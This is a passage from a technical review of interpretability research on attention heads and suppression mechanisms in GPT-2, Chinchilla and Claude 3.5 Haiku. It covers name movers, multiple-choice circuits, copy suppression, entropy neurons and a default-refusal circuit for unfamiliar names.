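The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the score fell less than 8% as much as it did with the S-inhibition patch. GPT-2 small is therefore mostly passing along the location of a name rather than the name itself.

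If this account is right, the model should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that names Mary a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 small then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

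Some parts of the circuit are less well established. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV circuits copy positions, or work out how induction heads produce a position signal. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output, but some of these attended to neither name. The name mover pattern may therefore differ between models even within the GPT-2 family.

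### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the older method to Chinchilla, a much larger Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They studied it answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each prompt listed four options labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so the model had to produce a letter.

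Multiple-choice question answering resembles IOI in that the answer is already in the prompt and the model has to select and copy it. It is also hard for smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when scored on the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%. The smaller model also failed when it only had to pick the option that matched a given word, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain its low scores.

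Lieberum and colleagues began by measuring how much each head and MLP layer directly favoured the right letter. For a component with output f on prompt p, they computed

Δ(p) = W_U f(p) / RMS_p − mean over A, B, C and D

where W_U converts the output to logits for the four letters and RMS_p is the model's final normalisation factor. If a component raised the logits of A, B, C and D by 1, 3, 1 and 1, for example, the mean would be 1.5, and its net effect in favour of B would be 1.5. Subtracting the mean leaves out components that merely make the model answer with some letter.

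Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching in all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer mostly switched the model to that answer.

The "correct letter" heads most closely resemble name movers. They attend from the final position to the label of the right option and copy the letter. Their attention cannot depend on the label alone, because a transformer processes text from left to right. The representation at the label "B" is computed without access to the text of option B, so it generally cannot indicate that B is right.

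That information reaches the correct letter heads through their queries. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, attend from the final position to the last tokens of the right option's text. Their output at the final position directs the correct letter heads to the matching label. S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 likewise shape the name movers' queries, but they divert attention from the wrong name, while the signal in Chinchilla attracts attention to the right item.

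Some of the circuit's other heads attend about equally to all four labels, some attend mostly to one fixed letter, and some late heads seem to amplify information already near the end of the prompt. Most of the 13 MLP layers strongly favour one or two particular letters when those letters are correct. A good score on the benchmark may therefore come from a general selection mechanism combined with several narrower ones.

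### What the Chinchilla study could only partly explain

Lieberum and colleagues studied what the correct letter heads match on. They found that they could compress the varying part of each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. In one head, the keys for the four labels lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed toward the corner for the right answer. This suggested that the heads compare positions in a list, with the query representing something like "second item".

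Chinchilla's correct letter heads apparently use a partly general representation of list position along with something specific to the letters A to D. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence had little effect. If the heads used only list position, changing the labels should also make no difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, patching the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

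Other results remained puzzling. The two components with the largest direct effect had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the change affect the rest of the model. On prompts where B was right, almost all 45 components had a negative effect when patched this way. The researchers suspected that other components were compensating, but did not establish this. They also did not find out how the content gatherers identify the right option, the step that requires knowledge of the answer.

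### The same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Anthropic team asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The first attribution graph held attention fixed, so it could not show why Haiku picked B.

The team hypothesized a longer version of the mover mechanism. The model would first copy the label "B" onto the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature would also be active. A query at the final position would match that feature, so a head would attend to "1945" and copy the "B" information stored there. This would lead later heads to attend to the label itself.

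Kamath and colleagues tested the central part with QK attributions. A fairly small group of heads carried the relevant edges, and "correct answer" features on the key side raised their attention scores. Part of this increase came from the query bias, which is the same on every prompt, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. The tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

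The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the key side for the tokens of option B. In two other experiments, they also added these features to the tokens for A or for C, which moved the model's answer toward that option. Haiku therefore uses these features to choose an option, at least on this prompt.

The Haiku heads correspond more closely to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads, since they attend to the text of the right option. The content gatherers may also match on a "correct answer" feature. But the two accounts differ in how the letter reaches the output. Chinchilla's content gatherers mainly direct other heads to the label, whereas the Haiku heads copy the label information themselves. In the last step of the Anthropic hypothesis, later heads attend to the label. This would make the two circuits more alike, but the steering tests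 did not isolate that step.

The improved method explains how Haiku uses a judgement that an option is correct, but most of how Haiku recognises 1945 as the correct answer is still unexplained. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine input from features on the answer that represent 1945 as the end of the war and features on the question that represent the end of World War II. Error nodes hide how information from the question reaches the answer.

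### Could "correct answer" features be the whole explanation?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, gives a reason to doubt that a model answers multiple-choice questions by marking the correct option as it reads the options. If the prompt lists the options before the question, the model cannot mark one as correct while reading them, because the question has not yet appeared. A similar problem arises if the question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first option is right depends on the second.

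The post tests several Llama 3 models on prompts with the question first and with the options first. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In three combinations of model and question type, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both orders. The post concludes that "correct answer" features cannot be the main mechanism.

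The argument rules them out as a complete explanation for prompts with the options first. The evidence about heads is weaker, because a list of heads that write to the output does not show what those heads match on. The same mover heads could respond to a "correct answer" feature in one case and to some other signal in the other, as the author acknowledges. None of the experiments involved Haiku, and the steering results in Haiku remain good evidence for prompts with the question first.

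Luger and colleagues later found that one of Haiku's answer-selecting heads also works outside multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the passages where it was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head also helped with classifying sentiment and with dialogue between two speakers. In every case they examined, its OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit matched a feature marking some content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

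The features that mark relevant content differ from case to case and point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. But the head's key weights map them close together, so it can respond to them in the same way. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, though they looked at only a handful of examples and "aren't fully convinced". If they are right, the head is a broader version of a GPT-2 name mover, which copies whichever name other heads direct it to.

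### Heads that change what they carry

A mover head's OV circuit is a linear map, so the head can turn the information at the attended position into something related instead of copying it literally.

An early example is the successor head, which moves an item to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. For a token t, they computed

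logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

where W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV circuit and W_U converts the result to logits. A head passed the test on "Monday" if the logit for "Tuesday" was higher than for any other day. To count as a successor head, it had to pass on more than half of a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens.

The heads can handle so many sequences because the model represents an item's position in a sequence partly separately from the kind of sequence. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "twelve", and also on "February" and "second". When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Similar edits often worked for other numbers and for months, but failed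 for days and letters. They also worked poorly when the new digit was smaller than the old one, because the heads are biased toward larger values in a way these features do not explain.

On ordinary text, succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement that the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B made to the model's predictions. The rest came partly from completing acronyms and predicting numbers larger than an earlier one.

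Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that seem to turn a word into its opposite. Given the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (*The opposite of "small" is "*), Haiku answers "grand". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for smallness lead to features for largeness. Most of the features involved are shared across languages, with 20 of 27 active on the English, French and Chinese versions of the prompt. The features for antonyms also mattered, but they seemed to act by changing where heads attend, which the first graphs could not show. The researchers guessed that "opposite heads" were responsible.

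Kamath and colleagues traced the edges from "small" to "large" to a limited group of heads. Features for "opposite" at the query position and features for adjectives at the key position help these heads attend to "petit". Suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made Haiku much less likely to predict "grand", and it began to predict "petit" and similar words such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

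As in successor heads, the OV circuit applies a fixed change and the QK circuit determines when to use it. A head that always turned "small" into "large" would be harmful in most texts, so it should attend to adjectives mainly when the context requires an opposite. The steering tests support this account of the attention, but only the attributions support the claim that the heads do the inverting themselves, and a single pair of words cannot establish how many others they can invert. The evidence on both points is stronger for successor heads, because Gould and colleagues tested the OV circuit directly on a broad set of tokens.

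### Heads that judge whether things fit

In another case studied by Kamath and colleagues, the result of the computation is where a head attends. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

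Concordance heads attend from the colour word, "yellow" or "red", back to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they clash. Together, the "banana" and "yellow" features raise the concordance heads' attention scores and lower those of the discordance heads. The "banana" and "red" features have the opposite effect.

The OV circuits of the concordance heads then activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "correct answer" features and the output "Yes". The OV circuits of the discordance heads activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to features for false statements and the output "No". Both groups read similar features from "banana", so the answer depends on which heads attend to it.

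To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that a claim may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

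The same heads help to check arithmetic. On "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5", and a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 contributes to the match. If the prompt has 6 in place of 5, the discordance heads attend more strongly. Again, there was no clear sign that Haiku first worked out the sum. It seems to check the numbers for a property that the right answer should have, which takes less computation but is presumably less reliable.

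GPT-2's duplicate-token heads are similar but simpler. They attend when two tokens match, and later components use their output as a sign of the match. The matching in Haiku covers a much wider range of relations, although the team has tested only a few kinds of statement.

Luger and colleagues studied another Haiku head that responds to things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in a certain country when one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any other. The head's own weights produce this effect. In the residual stream, countries and their cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but after the head's query and key projections the similarity is −0.47. GPT-2's name movers, by contrast, avoid "John" only because the outputs of other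 heads steer their attention away from it. Attending to mismatches explains only part of what the Haiku head does on ordinary text.

### Does attention work earlier in large models?

GPT-2 small's name movers are in the tenth and eleventh of its 12 layers, so they fetch the answer when the model has almost finished. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that their pruned graphs of Haiku, by contrast, often have nodes in every layer at the final position, but only in the earlier layers at previous positions. They took this to suggest that attention often fetches information early, and that much of the computation then happens at the final position.

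The shape of a graph is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it shows where information was written, not when a head moved it. Anything written to the residual stream in an early layer normally remains available later. For instance, GPT-2's name movers can read "Mary" in the tenth layer, although the name has been there from the start. An attribution graph of that circuit could have an early node at "Mary" and a long edge to the output, with no late nodes at "Mary". The graph can therefore have the same shape at earlier positions whether the movers are in early or late layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may also make information seem to originate earlier than it does, because it can collapse a chain of similar features into the first layer.

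Pruning could exaggerate the pattern by removing many weak late nodes at earlier positions that might matter together. But it would not normally remove a late node with a large effect, so pruning alone probably does not explain the pattern.

Nodes at the final position that depend on earlier words are better evidence. In the antonym prompt, features for opposites are active at that position in Haiku's middle layers, so the information that the prompt asks for an opposite must have arrived by then. But GPT-2 also moves information to the final position in stages. Its S-inhibition heads are in the eighth and ninth layers, before the name movers.

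The choice of prompts probably accounts for some of the difference. In IOI, the answer is a word from the text, so the model has nothing left to compute once it has copied the name. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model must fetch "Dallas" early enough to then work out Texas and Austin. The Haiku cases selected for publication also favour prompts that need this kind of further computation. Kamath and colleagues write that the original graphs were useless for many prompts because they lacked information about attention, and copying prompts such as those in IOI are likely to be among them.

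Two results that do not depend on pruned graphs support the idea that large models fetch answers proportionally earlier than GPT-2 small. In Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, the main content gatherers are in layers 19 to 26, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. Luger and colleagues likewise describe Haiku's answer-selecting head as a mid-layer head. In both models, some heads fetch a multiple-choice answer around the middle layers, even though the answer is a letter from the prompt. However, a multiple-choice question takes more work than IOI, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to model size and how much to the task.

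### The missing IOI graph

No one appears to have published an IOI attribution graph for a production model, which would allow a direct comparison with GPT-2 on the Mary and John sentence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) is the nearest equivalent. It traced IOI in GPT-2 small through features instead of whole heads, using transcoders for the MLP layers, and examined how individual features affect attention. This connects the original circuit to features, but only in the model where researchers had already found the circuit.

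A graph made with the original method would probably show only that Haiku copied the name. With QK attributions, researchers could check whether a signal that "John" is a repeat lowers attention to "John", as in GPT-2. Haiku might instead mark "Mary" as the likely recipient and attend to that mark, as it does with correct options in multiple-choice questions. Passages that mention both names twice would help to distinguish these two mechanisms, because a model that relies on repetition should make more mistakes on them, as GPT-2 small did. Researchers could also use the layers of the heads involved to compare timing in the two models on the same task.

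## Suppression: components that lower a token or switch off a feature

Unlike mover heads, which make the right answer more likely, some components make an answer less likely. Researchers use "suppression" for at least three ways of doing this. A component can lower a token's logit, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. It can turn another head's attention away from a position, which is how S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from copying "John". It can also inhibit a feature, which weakens or removes that feature's contribution.

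Attribution graphs can show a lowered logit as a negative edge to an output, but the original graphs hold attention fixed and leave out inactive features.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found heads in the IOI circuit that attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer. They called these heads negative name movers. It was unclear why training would produce heads that make the model worse at the task.

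McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying one of these heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, so "war" becomes more likely.

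The same rule explains why the head lowers the correct name in IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head lowers "Mary", though not by enough to change the model's top prediction. The rule also explains the "anti-induction" heads that Olsson and colleagues had seen in large models. These heads lower the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Across several GPT and Pythia models, heads that did this on random tokens also tended to lower the correct name in IOI. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both measures.

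About half of the head's benefit to the model's predictions comes from 5% of the tokens in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues sampled those tokens and found all three steps in 80% of cases.

### What head 10.7 attends to and writes

They also tested the account on the head's weights. For the attention step, they computed

score(t, s) = u_tᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E s)

where u_t is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token t, and MLP₀(W_E s) is the output of the first MLP layer for an earlier token s. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the highest-scoring s was t itself. In other words, when the model is about to predict a token, the head looks for that token in the text.

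GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so the head might have been matching the current token with earlier copies of it. Replacing u_t with the representation of t as an input token made the match much weaker, so the head responds mainly to predictions.

The test of the writing step was to calculate how attending to each token would change every logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. On ordinary text, this was true in 78.24% of the cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". When the attended token was among the ten but not the most suppressed, the most suppressed token was usually a close variant, such as "prison" for "prisons". Head 10.7 therefore suppresses a small group of related tokens, much as some induction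 heads match by meaning and not only by exact token.

### How much of the head's effect this explains

To put a number on the account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. They then calculated

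effect explained = 1 − D_CS / D_ablated

D_CS and D_ablated are average KL divergences, which measure how far the model's predictions moved from normal. D_CS is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_ablated is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the output is ablated. By this measure, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect. For example, a D_ablated of 0.100 and a D_CS of 0.023 would give 77%.

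This figure depends on several choices. The test used the head's real attention weights for the tokens it kept, so it did not check whether the account predicts how strongly the head attends. Recalculating the attention using only the directions for predicted tokens recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%. The account therefore explains the head's output better than it explains when the head acts.

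The result also depends on the measure, and the account explained 45% of the head's effect when the absolute change in the model's loss was used instead of KL divergence. Keeping only the attention part or only the output part also recovered more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score on either of these tests isn't unique to copy suppression. Head 10.7 scored higher than any of the others on the combined test.

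### Why it can help to lower a likely token

A model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the loss very little, while a confident mistake increases it a lot.

A suppression head can reduce the average loss even if it usually lowers the right answer's logit. Suppose earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 0.95, but in such contexts it comes next only 80% of the time. For simplicity, suppose one alternative gets all the remaining probability and comes next the other 20% of the time. The average loss is then 0.64. If a head lowers the repeated word's logit by about 1.56, the word's probability falls to 0.80 and the average loss falls to 0.50. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.22 when the repeated word is right, but falls from 3.00 to 1.61 when it is wrong.

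Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model's predictions more concentrated and increase its overconfidence, but head 10.7 does the opposite, more strongly than any other head. McDougall and colleagues also found that the head harms predictions on almost as many tokens as it helps.

However, reducing overconfidence may be a side effect. The head might have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers. Or it might counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which could arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. The shared matrix cannot be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

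The researchers suggested checking whether negative heads form when copying appears in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides related evidence from models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Heads that wrote a repeated name were hurting predictions before the heads that helped lower that name's logit had fully developed. This order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying. But the selected suppressing heads attended from the final position to the second occurrence of the repeated name, as S-inhibition heads do, so some of them may work by redirecting other heads' attention instead of lowering the logit themselves.

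### Haiku's features against "Austin" and "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues noticed something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In late layers, they often found features that are active just before a particular token but have strong negative output weights to it. When the model is about to name the capital of Texas, one such feature lowers the logit of "Austin". Another lowers the logit of "rabbit" at the end of a couplet where the model has planned "rabbit" as the rhyme.

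They suspect that these features regulate confidence, but are unsure exactly what the features do, why they are so common, and why they are prominent only in late layers. The features may be prominent late because they can respond to a prediction only after earlier layers have made it.

The "rabbit" feature also raises the logits of "ra" and "bit", which are pieces of the same word. This is hard to explain as a simple reduction in confidence. The feature may partly shift probability between different ways of splitting "rabbit" into tokens. The published description of the "Austin" feature includes no such effect, but whether the feature improves the model's predictions on average can't be determined from its output weights alone. Researchers could ablate it on a large set of texts and check whether the loss rises when "Austin" is a confident mistake and falls when "Austin" is right.

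These features do not perform copy suppression in the strict sense, because neither "Austin" nor "rabbit" occurs earlier in its prompt, so a head could not attend back to it. A transcoder feature also reads only the residual stream at its own position, whereas head 10.7 compares a prediction with earlier tokens.

GPT-2's MLP neurons provide a closer precedent. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared each neuron's output weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. It found prediction neurons, which strongly raise a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower a small set. Both kinds are typical of the later layers of GPT-2 medium, and the results were largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also places them in the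 last layers of OLMo-7B. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons in the final few layers.

This makes it less surprising that Haiku's negative features appear so late. But the most distinctive property of those features is that they are active just before the token they lower, and classifying neurons by their output weights does not show this. Lowering a logit can also rule out wrong answers, as some GPT-2 features do with years too early to end a date range.

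### Confidence neurons work differently

GPT-2 can also reduce confidence without singling out any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are.

Entropy neurons use the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. They write in directions that the logits barely depend on. This makes the stream larger, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, which reduces the differences between logits. If two logits differ by 3, the first token is about 20 times as probable as the second. If an entropy neuron increases the size of the stream by half, the difference falls to 2 and the ratio to about 7, but the order of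 the tokens stays the same.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons with and without letting the normalisation factor change. Holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect on the loss for entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

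One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small responds to induction. In one experiment, the model read a 100-token passage twice, with the neuron's activity during the second copy limited to its average level during the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too certain that the repetition will continue. Ablating induction heads reduced the neuron's activity, which suggests that it receives a signal from them. Copy suppression can also make the model less certain, but it does so by lowering specific tokens, and its explanation doesn't involve the normalisation step.

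Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift the model's predictions toward or away from overall token frequencies. These neurons act directly on the logits, but across the whole vocabulary at once.

Later work supports the basic account of entropy neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three of them in GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after they were trained as assistants, so these neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

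*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training. Removing entropy neurons from Phi-1.5 made it more likely to copy its answer from the prompt, and the overall change in answers was larger than for almost all random sets of neurons. Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B also shifted toward copying. A component that only rescales the logits could not change which token is most likely, so at least some of these neurons must also do something else.

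Haiku's "Austin" and "rabbit" features strongly affect particular tokens, so they are clearly not entropy neurons. Haiku may have entropy neurons too, but attribution graphs are badly suited to finding them. The method holds normalisation factors fixed, so a feature that acts only by changing those factors would have almost no edge to the output, and pruning would probably remove it.

### Has anyone found copy suppression in a production model?

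Copy suppression requires an attention head that responds to a predicted token, attends to an earlier occurrence of that token and lowers its logit. No published study appears to have shown all of this in Haiku or any other production model.

The evidence for copy suppression is weaker even in models close to GPT-2 small. When McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on IOI. They also found weaker cases in Pythia, but write that they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in these models.

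*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examined heads that help a model give a true answer when its prompt contains a false one. One theory is that these heads, including GPT-2's head 10.7, selectively suppress false statements. The study found only limited selectivity, which fits better with the heads suppressing copying in general, whether the copied statement is true or false.

Something similar happens in Gemma 3-12B-IT, a larger open model from Google. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied how negation makes the model switch from one answer to another. Restoring the outputs of five heads to what they had been without the negation shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. For one head, restoring only what it carried from the answer's tokens made the original answer more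 likely.

This head uses information from an earlier occurrence of a word, but the negation might make it either lower the original answer or stop promoting it. The test cannot distinguish between these, because restoring the earlier output would raise the original answer in both cases. The experiment also did not test whether the head responds to a prediction made by earlier layers.

Haiku could have copy suppression without its graphs showing it, because a single edge can combine the effects of many heads. Suppose mover heads add 2.0 to the "Sally" logit from the first mention of "Sally", and a copy suppression head subtracts 0.6 along a parallel route. The graph would show one positive edge of 1.4. The head loadings that Kamath and colleagues introduced could separate the two contributions, since a suppressing head would have a negative loading. Researchers could then check whether that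 head also lowers the logits of repeated words in other texts, and whether its attention depends on the model's current prediction.

### A default of not answering

The clearest case of suppression in Haiku acts on features instead of logits. Features for well-known people can switch off Haiku's "can't answer" features. This shows how a model can have a default response that other information overrides.

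When Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it invents an answer, pickleball, but when a user asks it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says that it has no definitive record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this difference to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

In the attribution graph for the first word of Haiku's apology, sports features pushed the model toward naming a sport, but "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and these also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

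When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. For Batkin, the assistant format contributes 2 and the unfamiliar-name features contribute 1.5, so the total is 3.5 and the feature is active. For Jordan, the assistant format still contributes 2, but the unfamiliar-name features are inactive and the known-person features contribute −2.5. The total is −0.5, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and the model can say "Basketball".

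### What happened when researchers steered the circuit

Several tests supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

If features for unfamiliar names promote refusal, activating them on the Jordan question should make the model refuse, but doing so was not enough. Jordan's known-person features may have remained strong enough to prevent refusal, or the unfamiliar-name features may matter less than they appear to in the diagram.

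The successful interventions also had to be very strong relative to the features' activity on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism. A large intervention can change an answer even if the connection normally contributes little, so the results are better evidence that these features can control the response than of how much they usually control it.

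The circuit may also explain one of Haiku's mistakes. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an author of the Haiku study, it said it could not confidently name one.

None of the known-answer features the team had identified were active on the Batson question, and activating them made Haiku invent a paper. Several were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually refused.

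A likely explanation is that recognising Karpathy's name turned off Haiku's default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper. If so, the circuit estimates whether an answer is likely to be available but does not check that it is. This single natural example does not show how many of Haiku's errors arise in the same way.

### Defaults in other models

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features in Gemma 2 for known and unknown entities and shown that they affect whether it refuses. Recognising an entity and deciding whether to answer may be separate steps, though. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Gemma 2-2B distinguishes real entities from invented ones very well, and even obscure real entities from common ones, but the direction that best detects these differences is not the one that controls hallucination. This might also help explain why activating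 unfamiliar-name features in Haiku did not cause a refusal.

The default can also be reversed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no distinct feature for making up an answer, which suggests that this model tries to answer by default and needs a particular signal to refuse.

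Kazei could make the model begin a refusal by pushing its residual stream in a suitable direction, but only about a third of the responses were actual refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the residual stream gave the same refusal rate. This is a reason for caution about Haiku, because its graph for the Batkin prompt explains only the first word of the apology.

Inhibition of a default answer also occurs outside factual questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the default answer, "No". When the model detects an injection, earlier features respond to the injected vector and inhibit the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these inhibit the same set of gates.

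The Gemma circuit and Haiku's default refusal both seem to depend on training the model as an assistant. The Gemma circuit is absent from the version without that training. GPT-2 was never trained this way, so it would be surprising to find either circuit there in the same form.

### Why graphs hide successful inhibition

In the invented Jordan example, the "can't answer" feature ends up inactive, so it has no node in a standard attribution graph, and the graph can't show the negative edge of −2.5 into it. If the contribution had been only −0.5, the feature would have stayed active at 1.5, and the graph could have shown the edge. The method can therefore miss inhibition that is strong enough to switch a feature off.

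The same problem can affect logits. A graph traces back from the model's most likely outputs, so if copy suppression makes "love" too unlikely to be among them, a graph that explains "war" has no node for "love". The graph for "Austin" did include the suppressed token, because "Austin" remained the model's answer despite the feature that lowered its logit.

Pairing the Jordan question with the Batkin one avoided this problem because the Batkin question showed which inactive features to trace on the Jordan question. When nobody can guess a suitable pair, Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more systematically by ablating active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones switch on. But if two features inhibit the same target, ablating either one alone might reveal nothing.

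Inhibitory connections are hard to identify from the weights alone, without choosing a prompt. Many negative weights between features are interference, meaning that they have little to do with how the model behaves on real text. One way to filter out interference is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but this would also discard the most effective inhibitory connections, where one feature consistently prevents the other from being active.

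*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in vision research, where common tools handle inhibition badly because the usual activation function sets negative inputs to zero. It recommends studying images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. In the Jordan question, the assistant format similarly excites the "can't answer" features while the name leads to their inhibition.

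In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations still listed how to find important suppressive edges as an open question. To argue convincingly that Haiku lacks a particular suppressive motif, researchers would need prompts on which the target should be active without suppression, and a test that could detect the target's return. They would also need to measure each head's contribution separately, because positive and negative contributions might cancel.

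Haiku's known-person circuit has no established counterpart in GPT-2, but the early studies mostly measured whole attention heads, so they would usually have missed one MLP feature switching off another.

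## Parallel pathways, redundancy and backup

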